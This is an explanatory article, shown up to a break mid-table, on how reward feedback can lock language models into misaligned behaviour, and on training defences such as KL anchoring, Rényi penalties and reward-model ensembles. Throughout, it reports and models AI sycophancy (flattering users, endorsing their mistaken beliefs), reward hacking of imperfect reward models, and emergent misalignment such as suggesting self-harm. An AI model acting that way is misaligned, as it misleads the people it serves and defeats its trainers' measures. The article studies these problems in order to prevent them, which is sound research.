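# Training interventions against misaligned steady states

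## How feedback can hold bad behaviour in place

Most chatbots are trained with feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate well more likely. But a learner's behaviour determines what feedback it receives, so a bad habit can produce the evidence that sustains it, a problem economists studied long before chatbots existed. A chatbot that flatters its users gets approval for flattery. If it hardly ever offers an unwelcome correction, it gets almost no information about how users would react to one.

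A *steady state* is behaviour that produces feedback that leads the learner to keep behaving that way. It is *misaligned* when the people training the system don't want that behaviour. Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent a misaligned steady state or move a learner out of one. Trainers can keep the learner close to an earlier version they trust, discount scores that look unreliable, reward experimentation, collect fresh human judgements, or check a random sample of its work. Others argue instead that the learner itself has to change. A steady state can persist for different reasons, and which approach might work depends largely on the reason.

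### The training loop

A learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how feedback shapes the policy behind ChatGPT. The company takes a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. It then gives the model prompts, rates the responses, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely.

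Few of those ratings come directly from people, because training needs far more than people could supply. Most come from a *reward model*, a second model trained on human judgements to score responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns a score r for each response such that the labeller picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). If the scores are equal, this probability is 50%, and if the first response leads by two points, it is about 88%.

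That score is a *proxy reward*. The quality it is supposed to measure is the *true reward*, which nobody observes directly.

Within a training run, the reward model usually stays fixed while training pushes the policy towards higher scores, so bad behaviour can persist if the reward model scores it highly. Between runs, developers may collect new human judgements of the latest model's outputs and refit the reward model, but the behaviour can still persist if people keep approving of it.

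The second kind of trouble appeared publicly in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger, which researchers call *sycophancy*. The update included, among other changes, an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began rolling it back three days later. Because the rollback came so quickly, we can't know from this episode whether the flattery would have survived further training. But the worse model had done well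 on the feedback OpenAI routinely collected, and people had to overrule that feedback to remove it.

### Two actions and one belief

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the feedback loop to a model that can be solved by hand. A learner answers users who hold a mistaken belief. Each time, it either flatters the user by agreeing or answers honestly by correcting them, and the user either approves or doesn't. Flattery wins approval with fixed probability pS, and honesty with fixed probability pH. The learner isn't given these probabilities, and its objective is to get as much approval as possible.

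This differs from an ordinary learning problem because the learner is restricted in what it can believe. It uses a single number, θ, for the approval rate of flattery, and must take the approval rate of honesty to be 1 − θ. It can believe that users like flattery and dislike honesty, or the reverse, but not that they mostly like both. A learner whose possible beliefs leave out the truth, as these usually do, is a *misspecified learner*.

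What will it come to believe? Let s be the share of flattery among its responses. A fraction s × pS of all responses are flattery that won approval, and a fraction (1 − s) × (1 − pH) are honest answers that failed to win it. Given the restriction, both count as evidence that agreement pays, and everything else counts against. Call the sum of the two fractions A. The average log-probability that a belief θ gives to the record is then A ln θ + (1 − A) ln(1 − θ), which is highest at θ = A. So the belief that fits best is

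θ = s × pS + (1 − s) × (1 − pH).

Xu and colleagues reach the same formula by minimizing the *KL divergence* between what the learner expects and what happens. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The learner flatters when θ is above one half and answers honestly when θ is below it.

The formula is a straight line in s, so its values at the two ends determine the rest. A learner that always flatters ends up with θ = pS, and one that is always honest ends up with θ = 1 − pH. Ignoring cases where either pS or pH is exactly one half, there are four regions, depending on whether each rate is above or below one half.

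| Approval rates | Where the restricted learner settles | What a learner that knew both rates would do |
|---|---|---|
| pS above 0.5, pH below 0.5 | Flattery | Flatter |
| pH above 0.5, pS below 0.5 | Honesty | Answer honestly |
| Both above 0.5 | Flattery or honesty, depending on where it starts | Whichever wins more approval |
| Both below 0.5 | Nowhere: it keeps switching | Whichever wins more approval |

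In the last region, whatever the learner does usually fails. Under the restriction, each failure counts as evidence for the alternative, so the learner switches back and forth indefinitely.

Two particular settings will be useful throughout.

In **Case A**, users approve of flattering answers with probability pS = 0.6 and honest ones with probability pH = 0.8. The fitted belief is θ = 0.2 + 0.4s, which exceeds one half when s, the share of flattering responses, exceeds 0.75. If 80 of 100 responses are flattering, on average 48 of those win approval and 4 of the 20 honest ones don't, so θ = 0.52 and the learner keeps flattering. If 70 are flattering, the counts are 42 and 6, so θ = 0.48 and the learner becomes honest. The learner therefore locks in once flattery exceeds 75% of its responses, and it eventually flatters every time. It then gets 60% approval and estimates that honesty would get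 40%, when honesty would actually get 80%.

In **Case B**, pS = 0.7 and pH = 0.4, so θ = 0.6 + 0.1s, which is above one half whatever the learner does. Flattery is the only steady state, and every starting point leads to it.

In case A, approving honesty more often than flattery was not enough to guarantee honesty. This learner is certain to become honest only when pH is above one half *and* pS is below it. Those conditions cover a quarter of a square chart of all possible pairs of approval rates, whereas a learner that knew both rates would be honest on half of it.

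Economists have a name for the state at the end of case A. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define one by two conditions: the action is the best one given the learner's belief, and the belief is the best fit, among those the learner can hold, to the data that the action produces. Neither condition requires the belief to be true. All-out flattery in case A passes both tests, and the belief behind it even predicts the observed 60% approval perfectly. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a learner's behaviour settles down at all, it settles on an equilibrium of this kind. The converse fails in general, since a learner that optimizes exactly may never reach some of the equilibria. A list of equilibria is best read as a list of candidates for where a learner might end up. (Xu and colleagues use a broader notion that also takes in the endless switching. They extend it to deception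 under a risk of being caught, and conclude that designers should constrain what the learner is able to believe.)

### The test on six language models

Xu and colleagues then checked whether real language models show the four regions. They used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. A simulated user made a false statement like "I think the earth is flat, right?", and the model chose between AGREE and CORRECT. A program then randomly gave the choice a score of 1 or 0, with the approval rate for that choice as the probability of a 1. They instructed the model to maximize a "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at the history to see what gets rewarded.

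The experimenters divided the chart of approval rates into a 10 by 10 grid. At each grid point, they ran 50 steps with each of 10 random seeds and measured behaviour over the last 10 steps. They did not retrain the models. The models learned only from the prompt, which included a record of the ten most recent interactions.

The results largely matched the theory. When honesty usually won approval and flattery usually didn't, the median rate of flattery was close to zero in all six models. When the approval rates were reversed, the models flattered nearly all the time. When both answers usually won approval, results varied widely, and some runs got stuck on agreeing even though correcting would also have worked. When both usually failed, the models switched between them more often than in any other condition.

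This is decent evidence that lock-in happens and that the approval rates govern it, but weaker evidence that the restricted belief causes it. The model remembers only ten interactions, so ten agreeing answers in a row remove every correction from the prompt and leave it with no data about honesty. It could then stay stuck even if it were able to believe that users like both agreement and correction. The switching doesn't settle the cause either, because many learners with nothing wrong in their beliefs would try the other option after a string of failures. The results do support part of what Xu and colleagues claim, that these models don't act as though they knew the true approval rates.

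The experiment also has the model read a history instead of being trained on it. Xu and colleagues defend this substitution by citing research that treats learning from a prompt as a form of Bayesian inference (updating beliefs by the rules of probability). The experiment doesn't test whether changes to a model's weights follow the same map of regions.

### Three different causes

If we force the model in case A, which has settled into flattery, to answer honestly one time in ten, the result depends on what was wrong with it.

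Suppose first that the learner could believe anything about the two approval rates but had never tried honesty. Perhaps it guessed that honesty would win approval half the time. Forcing it to answer honestly supplies the *missing data*. The honest answers win approval 80% of the time, against 60% for flattery, so the learner switches to honesty.

Xu and colleagues' restricted learner gets exactly the same data, and its fitted belief falls from 0.6 to 0.56. This is still above one half, so the learner keeps flattering even though it has seen the evidence, a failure called *misspecification*.

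In case B, both learners correctly estimate that users approve of flattery more, so forced honesty would not change either estimate. The cause of the problem is *biased feedback*, because approval isn't what the trainers wanted.

Real systems probably mix all three, but the literature has examples in which one or another dominates.

**Missing data** can leave even a very good learner with false beliefs. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study a decision-maker who knows that outcomes follow a straight line, starts with an open mind about its intercept and slope, and updates beliefs flawlessly. For example, suppose that sales are really 10 + 2x when an advertiser buys x units of advertising, at a cost of x²/10. The best choice is x = 10, but an advertiser who believes that sales are 15 + x will buy 5 units and get exactly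 the 20 sales they expected, so they see no sign of an error. Kaji and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, small changes in belief don't vary spending enough to reveal the true slope, because spending settles as the belief does. For almost every true line that meets the conditions, the learner ends up permanently with a wrong slope.

Something similar happens in language models whose weights did change. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, trained models on tasks where the model has to ask questions before answering, such as diagnosing a simulated patient. Rewards went up during training while the questions got no more informative, and sometimes less. When they replaced everything the patient said with "Unknown", the score fell from 41.25 to 30.50 before training, but only from 61.00 to 55.50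 after training. The trained model did better overall while relying less on what the patient told it. Missing data only partly explains this. Zou and colleagues also find that the models made poor use of the good answers they did get, so good questions earned little credit and each weakness kept the other in place.

Lock-in can also be a matter of degree. Much reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of each action directly, without an explicit belief about approval rates. In the two-action setting, such training pushes towards the better action with an average strength proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the share of honest answers. When only 1% of answers are honest, the push towards honesty is about a twenty-fifth as strong as at an even split. In case A, this learner isn't locked in permanently, but it is effectively locked in during a training run of limited length.

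**Biased feedback** is the cause with the most evidence in language models, although that evidence is less one-sided than it once looked. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed human preference judgements and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. All else equal, people also preferred truthful responses.

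Shapira and colleagues explain in two steps how a bias in the labels becomes a bias in the policy. When labellers favour agreement over correction on a prompt where the user is wrong, by a suitably averaged measure, the reward model gives agreement the higher average score. Training against that reward model then makes agreement more common. They tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a mistaken suggestion from the user. For each question, they collected 64 agreeing responses and 64 correcting ones and compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the top-scoring response from a growing number of candidates made sycophancy more frequent. On the rest, where correction scored higher, the same procedure made sycophancy less frequent.

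In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded responses from three collections of human preferences, taking into account whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They measured how often the preferred response was the more agreeable of the two, minus how often it was the less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two chatbots, and slightly negative in Community Alignment, which samples annotators across five countries.

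These results make it hard to say that human feedback looks like case B in general, though it does on some topics, with some labellers and some formats.

Feedback can also be biased because the learner supplies it. Some training methods let a model score its own answers, which saves the expense of labelling. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports that such training goes wrong when the scores track the model's confidence, especially on incorrect answers. The model then rewards its own confident errors, and its accuracy stops improving.

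A reward model also has biases that no labeller introduced, because it learns from a limited number of comparisons and makes errors. A policy trained hard enough against it will find these errors. *Reward hacking* is exploiting them to earn a high proxy reward without doing the task. *Overoptimization* is training past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

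Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimized against an imperfect reward model. Since nobody can measure the true reward, they used one reward model in place of human judges and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimized policies against the proxies. The gold reward at first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and later fell. The proxy reward kept rising, so the proxy score alone would not have revealed the decline.

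More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The five-hundredfold increase from 600 to 300,000 raises that square root by about 40%. Both experiments use a model in place of people, so they show what goes wrong when a proxy copies its judge imperfectly. Any bias in the judge would add to that error.

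An overoptimized policy can be a steady state because a frozen reward model keeps giving high scores to the behaviour that exploits it.

**Misspecification** is the hardest of the three to identify in a real language model. The clearest example is a human one, which Esponda and Pouzo take from the psychology literature. An instructor praises students after a good performance and criticizes them after a bad one. Performance in this example is pure luck, so a bad performance tends to be followed by a better one and a good performance by a worse one. The instructor doesn't allow for this and so concludes that criticism helps and praise hurts. No amount of experience will correct this error. The instructor has plenty of data on both praise and criticism, but the right explanation isn't among those the instructor can consider.

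A reward model or a policy might also be subject to a restriction like the one that Xu and colleagues impose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest how this could happen. A preference dataset full of valid claims rewards agreement for good reasons, but a model may learn only that agreement is rewarded. It would then treat being right and being agreeable as the same thing. This is plausible, but the exact form of the restriction, in which approval of one answer is the complement of approval of the other, is an assumption that Xu and colleagues chose for its simplicity. They did not measure it in any model.

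### Keeping a learner out and getting it out

A training tool can prevent a learner from entering a misaligned steady state or move it out of one it has already settled into. One of these can take far more effort than the other.

In case A, flattery is easy to prevent. A learner that starts with an even split of flattery and honesty arrives at θ = 0.4 and becomes honest without any help. A tool only needs to keep flattery from passing 75% while the early evidence comes in. Stopping flattery once it is established is harder, and how much harder depends on how much the learner remembers. If the record holds only 1,000 flattering answers, it takes 334 honest ones to tip the belief, assuming average approval rates. A learner that remembers only its last ten answers needs only three honest ones.

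In case B, getting the learner to try honesty doesn't help, because every mixture of the two answers leads back to flattery. Someone has to change the approval rates. Suppose better-instructed labellers raise the approval of honesty from 0.4 to 0.75 and leave flattery at 0.7. They now approve honesty more often than flattery, and a fresh learner starting from an even split will become honest. But a learner that has already settled on flattery gives no honest answers, so the improved labels never reach it and its belief stays at 0.7. To make it honest, the trainers would also have to make honesty more than 44% of its answers. Alternatively, they could bring approval of flattery below one half, so that the learner's own flattering answers start to provide evidence against flattery.

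## Anchoring the learner to a trusted reference policy

KL anchoring penalizes the learner for its KL divergence from a *reference policy* whose behaviour the trainers already trust, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. This requires no new labels. Better labels cost money, and a learner that has settled into a steady state may never give the answers that score well under them.

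A reward model is trained on comparisons between responses that some earlier model wrote. Its scores for similar responses rest on evidence, but its scores for very different ones are extrapolations, and with enough training the policy exploits the errors in them. The trainers can't correct these errors because they don't know which scores are wrong, but anchoring can at least keep the policy where the scores have been reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this as the main purpose of the KL penalty in RLHF, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives much the same account.

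The argument works better for a reward model's own errors than for biases in the labels. If labellers like flattery, the reward model will overrate it everywhere, including close to the reference policy. Anchoring then helps only if the reference policy flatters less than the labellers would like.

### The objective and its solution

Write π for the policy, π₀ for the reference and r for the reward. The trainers look for the policy that maximizes

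average reward under π − β × KL(π‖π₀).

The KL divergence here is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own responses y. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the policy gives more responses that the reference rarely gives. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily.

To find the best policy, imagine moving a sliver of probability from response b to response a. The average reward changes in proportion to r(a) − r(b). The penalty changes in proportion to β times the gap between ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) and ln(π(b)/π₀(b)). At the optimum no such move can help, so the two changes must be equal for every pair of responses. That gives

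π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the reference gives two responses equally often and one scores a point higher. With β = 1, the anchored policy gives the higher-scoring response about 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1, it does so about 22,000 times as often, and the anchor has almost no effect on that choice. A response that the reference never gives stays at zero probability, however high its score.

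### An anchor in the two-action model

We calculated the numbers in this subsection by combining Xu and colleagues' formula for the learner's belief with the solution above. Xu and colleagues do not study anchoring, and the numbers do not come from any published result.

The learner expects approval θ for flattery and 1 − θ for honesty, a difference of 2θ − 1. Its log-odds of flattery, meaning ln(s/(1 − s)), are therefore

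log-odds of flattery = reference log-odds + (2θ − 1)/β.

In case A the belief is θ = 0.2 + 0.4s, so the last term equals (0.8s − 0.6)/β. A steady state is a share of flattery s that satisfies the equation when θ is the belief that s produces.

In one example, the reference flatters 20% of the time and the learner has been flattering every time, so θ = 0.6. With β = 0.05, the anchor lowers flattery to 93%. The other 7% of answers are honest and mostly win approval, which lowers θ to 0.57. If the learner refits its belief to each round of answers, flattery then falls to 82%, then 44%, then below 1%. The anchor removes the misaligned steady state even though the learner's model still can't represent users who like both kinds of answer.

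With β = 0.02, the anchor is too weak, because the settled learner gives only about two honest answers in 10,000, too few to shift its belief. Still, the anchor raises the share of flattering answers above which the learner locks in from 75% to about 82%. The trap disappears once β is above roughly 0.037.

A stronger anchor is not always better. With β = 1, flattery settles at 13% rather than near zero, because the penalty also limits how much more honest the learner can become than its reference. If the reference itself flatters 90% of the time, β = 1 leaves a single steady state, with flattery at about 91%. Without an anchor, this learner could have settled on honesty from a good start.

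| Case | Flattery in the reference | β | Where flattery settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.02 | Almost never or almost always, depending on the start |
| A | 20% | 0.05 | Almost never |
| A | 20% | 1 | 13% |
| A | 90% | 1 | 91% |
| B | 20% | 0.05 | Above 99% |
| B | 20% | 1 | 24% |

In case B, where users really do approve of flattery more, the anchor can only limit how often the learner flatters. At β = 1, flattery settles at 24%, slightly above the reference policy's rate. The feedback still favours flattery, so if the trainers remove the penalty, the learner will end up flattering every time.

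These values of β apply to a reward between 0 and 1. Other training runs scale their rewards differently, so 0.037 is not a recommended setting. The trainers also couldn't calculate the threshold in advance, because it depends on approval rates they don't know.

### Reward errors that the penalty misses

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, found little benefit from KL penalties of different strengths. The gold reward depended only on how far a policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving away sooner, much as ending the run early would have. At any given distance, the penalized policies earned a higher proxy reward with no measurable gain in gold reward. The researchers warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings, so it is weak evidence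 about KL penalties in general.

Stopping early still helps if the trainers know where to stop. Kwa and colleagues asked whether a small KL divergence guarantees little damage. They write the proxy reward U as the true reward V plus an error X, and the answer depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a level t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t, as it does for financial returns. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal, that chance shrinks faster.

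Their first theorem is that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence, however small, some policy achieves both.

Suppose the reference's responses score above t with probability 1/t³, so scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces such scores once in a thousand responses, and otherwise copies the reference, raises its average reward by more than a point with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. A less extreme policy could get a similar gain by raising the frequency of scores above 10 from one response in a thousand to one in ten, but its KL divergence would be higher, at 0.37. If the probability were e^−t instead, each policy would gain about a point, but the more extreme one would have the higher KL divergence (0.99 against 0.67).

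If those extreme scores are all error, the proxy reward rises sharply while the true reward stays about the same as under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Light tails rule this out because they allow only a small gain in reward when the KL divergence is small. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the trainers relax the penalty.

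Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha, produce light-tailed or heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on the random tokens. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that using it in 1% of responses would add about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They could not search every sequence, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, but these results are reasonable evidence that catastrophic Goodhart is not the usual way reward models of this kind fail.

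The reassuring theorem assumes that reward errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and independence is the more doubtful assumption. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw the true reward fall under heavy optimization, which shouldn't happen if both assumptions held. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, and they give an example in which a little dependence is enough. True quality is normally distributed, and the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad responses but makes large, unbiased errors on mediocre ones. A very high score is then far more likely to be an overestimate of a mediocre response than an accurate score for an excellent one. Selecting for higher and higher scores therefore brings average quality back to mediocre, even though no tail is heavy. A KL penalty doesn't separate the accurate high scores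 from the overestimates, so some trainers combine it with several reward models, whose disagreement may flag the doubtful scores.

A more direct repair for heavy tails is to measure distance differently. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures with an adjustable order α that approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. In the example above, the policy made some responses a million times likelier. KL divergence takes the logarithm of that ratio, which is about 14, and then averages over all the policy's responses. Because only one response in a thousand is affected, this adds just 0.014. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio first, which gives about 1,000, and then takes the logarithm, which gives 6.9. The milder exploit, with scores above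 10, has a Rényi divergence of 2.4, so the extreme exploit now receives the larger penalty.

Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, whose tails shrink like exp(−t^θ) with θ below 1 (this θ is unrelated to the learner's belief). The limit prevents runaway proxy scores, but the theorem does not show that the true reward increases.

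They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a small reward model, with a stronger reward model as the judge. The small model's scores weren't naturally heavy-tailed, so they raised each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping its sign, to make them heavy-tailed. Under a KL penalty, the judge's score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. A second experiment, in which the policy exploited a reward model by writing near-nonsense, showed a similar contrast.

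These results support the theory in the conditions it was built for, but they don't show that ordinary reward models need the change. The comparison also used the same coefficient for every order. Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so part of the advantage could come from a stricter penalty.

Rényi anchoring may have a further drawback for a learner that has stopped trying honesty. The optimal Rényi-anchored policy can give zero probability to every response that scores below some threshold, and the learner would then collect no evidence about those responses. A KL-anchored policy keeps some probability on every response that the reference gives.

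### A test on emergent misalignment

The most detailed recent comparison of anchoring with other defences concerns *emergent misalignment*. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security holes, can start to misbehave on unrelated questions. It might suggest self-harm to someone who asked about everyday life. The comparison tests whether an anchor can stop bad behaviour from spreading, though this isn't strictly a steady state, because the bad examples come from outside and not from the learner's own behaviour. OpenAI has also found emergent misalignment during reinforcement learning, where the learner generates its own data.

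Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four sets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. They then asked the models open-ended questions on other subjects. GPT-4o mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and the researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

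One defence used by Kaczér and colleagues was a KL penalty towards the original model, with a coefficient of 0.1. Another used *persona vectors*, adding an "evil" direction to the model's internal activations during training so that learning does less to build that direction into the weights. A third mixed in ordinary good examples at a rate of 5%. They chose answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and discarded refusals because these had made the trained models less coherent.

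They also checked whether each defence got in the way of harmless learning. One task was algebra with the operators swapped around, so that a plus sign might stand for another operation. The other was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in per cent, were:

| | No defence | KL penalty | Persona vectors | Chosen good examples |
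|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers after training on bad code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| After bad legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| After bad medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| After bad security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Correct answers, first level of swapped algebra | 30.0 | 0.0 | 34.9 | 36.1 |
| Correct answers, Faroese | 41.6 | 44.6 | 48.8 | 40.3 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the emergent misalignment in every case. It also stopped the model from learning the swapped algebra at any of the three levels, although the model had no trouble with ordinary algebra. The solution to the objective predicts this. The original model gives almost no probability to an answer that treats plus as something else, so the penalty for learning to give that answer is very high.

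The Faroese result is harder to explain that way, because the untrained model got every question wrong, yet the penalized model learned the task slightly better than the model with no defence. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often the penalty would hurt performance on realistic tasks.

In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, stronger penalties reduced accuracy more. A smaller Qwen model solved 66% of the test problems before training and 91% after training without a penalty. With penalty coefficients of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, it solved 88%, 78% and 61%, so the strongest penalty left it less accurate than before training. Persona vectors lowered the score further, to 38% at the strength used in the main experiment. Mixing in good examples, chosen at random in this test, did not lower the score.

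Kaczér and colleagues conclude that chosen good examples are the best defence overall, but that ranking depends on the goal. They want customers to be able to teach a model unusual things, so they fault the KL penalty for also limiting the narrow bad behaviour, roughly halving the rate of insecure code. For someone trying to keep bad behaviour out, that is a benefit. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the KL penalty also left fewer misaligned answers than the chosen examples did on three of the four datasets. Most of these scores come from single training runs, so small differences between the defences mean little.

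The misalignment itself may also be less stable than it looks from the numbers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the onset and reversal of the misalignment are highly sensitive to minor features of the training data, including response length.

A more serious worry is that the penalty's effect may not last once it is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment spreads after minimal training without it. Soligo and colleagues attribute this to broad misalignment being more stable than narrow misalignment and requiring smaller changes to the weights. The penalty keeps the model from becoming broadly misaligned while it is applied, but broad misalignment remains the easier solution to reach.

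Changing the learning schedule may not help either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong runs that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned.

In case B of the two-action model, too, flattery stays at 24% only while the penalty applies. A developer who anchors one training run and then fine-tunes the model without an anchor may lose the protection quickly.

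### Which training recipes keep the penalty

The penalty was a standard part of RLHF, but many recent recipes for training models to reason leave it out. Much of this work uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The usual GRPO objective includes a KL penalty towards a reference policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this objective for DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, and *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) also uses a fixed reference. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, removes the penalty, as *BFS-PO* (2026) describes.

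The reasons for removing the anchoring penalty vary. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to decide when a question needs long reasoning and when a quick answer will do. The original model rarely gives quick answers, so the penalty would discourage the behaviour that training is meant to find. This is a harmless version of the problem with the reference that flatters 90% of the time. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a project on science and mathematics problems, dropped the penalty because the policy and the reference would not both fit in the memory of its two graphics processors. Trainers who update only a small add-on to the model, as Kaczér and colleagues did, don't need to store a second model, because they can recover the reference by switching the add-on off.

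The original case for anchoring is also weaker on reasoning tasks, because a program can often check a mathematical answer against the correct one, and the check is as reliable for unfamiliar solutions as for familiar ones. Success without a penalty on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that the penalty is unnecessary when training on human approval, where the reward can fail as soon as the policy produces unfamiliar outputs.

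Some recipes keep a KL penalty but measure it from a recent copy of the learner. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) does this in experiments that train models from scratch. In a task where reward came only at the end, GRPO collapsed without the penalty, and its errors increased during training. That is a good reason to keep the penalty, but measuring it from a recent copy limits only how fast the learner changes, not how far it can move over the whole run.

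In case A, an anchor to the learner's own previous policy leaves the tipping point at exactly 75% flattery. Above that share, each round adds a little more flattery, and the reference moves with the learner. The anchor therefore delays full flattery but doesn't prevent it. Only a fixed reference, or a restart from the original model in each round, limits how far the learner can move in total. A recipe with a KL penalty may therefore offer no protection against a misaligned steady state, depending on which policy the penalty uses as its reference.

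## Distrusting the reward where it is uncertain

A KL penalty discourages an unusual response equally whether its score is accurate or little better than a guess. With pessimism, trainers instead lower the estimated reward of each response in proportion to the uncertainty about it, so the policy can still move far towards responses whose scores are based on good evidence.

A reward model that is right on average can still mislead training, because training favors the responses it overestimates. Suppose a policy writes 100 equally good responses, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average, or about 3.9 points with 10,000 responses. More generally, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that if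 the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overestimate from picking the best of K responses is at most σ√(2 ln K), where σ measures the spread of the errors.

*Best-of-N* selection means picking the highest-scoring of N responses. It doesn't change the policy's weights, so it can't create a steady state by itself, but it is a convenient way to test how reliable a reward model remains as the search for high scores intensifies.

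### Lower confidence bounds

The basic pessimistic score is a *lower confidence bound*:

lower confidence bound = estimated reward − λ × uncertainty.

The trainers choose λ, which sets how heavily uncertainty counts. Suppose λ is large enough that no estimate is wrong by more than λ times its uncertainty, and the learner picks the response with the highest lower bound. The true reward of that response is at least its bound, which is at least as high as the bound of the truly best response. The best response's bound is below its true reward by at most 2λ times the uncertainty *about the best response*, so the learner loses at most that much true reward compared with picking the best response.

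Pessimism, or lowering reward estimates where they are uncertain, keeps very inaccurate estimates for bad responses from doing harm. Without it, a single badly overrated response could cause a large loss. But a pessimistic learner will also pass over an excellent response if too little is known about it. This is a problem for a learner that has never tried honesty, because it may pass over honest responses for that reason.

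### Three ways to combine reward models

An ordinary reward model gives a score with no indication of how uncertain it is. An ensemble supplies one: train several reward models separately and see how much they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the members' scores into one reward:

- the mean of the scores
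- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization

Suppose three reward models score a plain answer and an elaborate one to the same question, and λ is 0.5.

| | Plain answer | Elaborate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Reward model 2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
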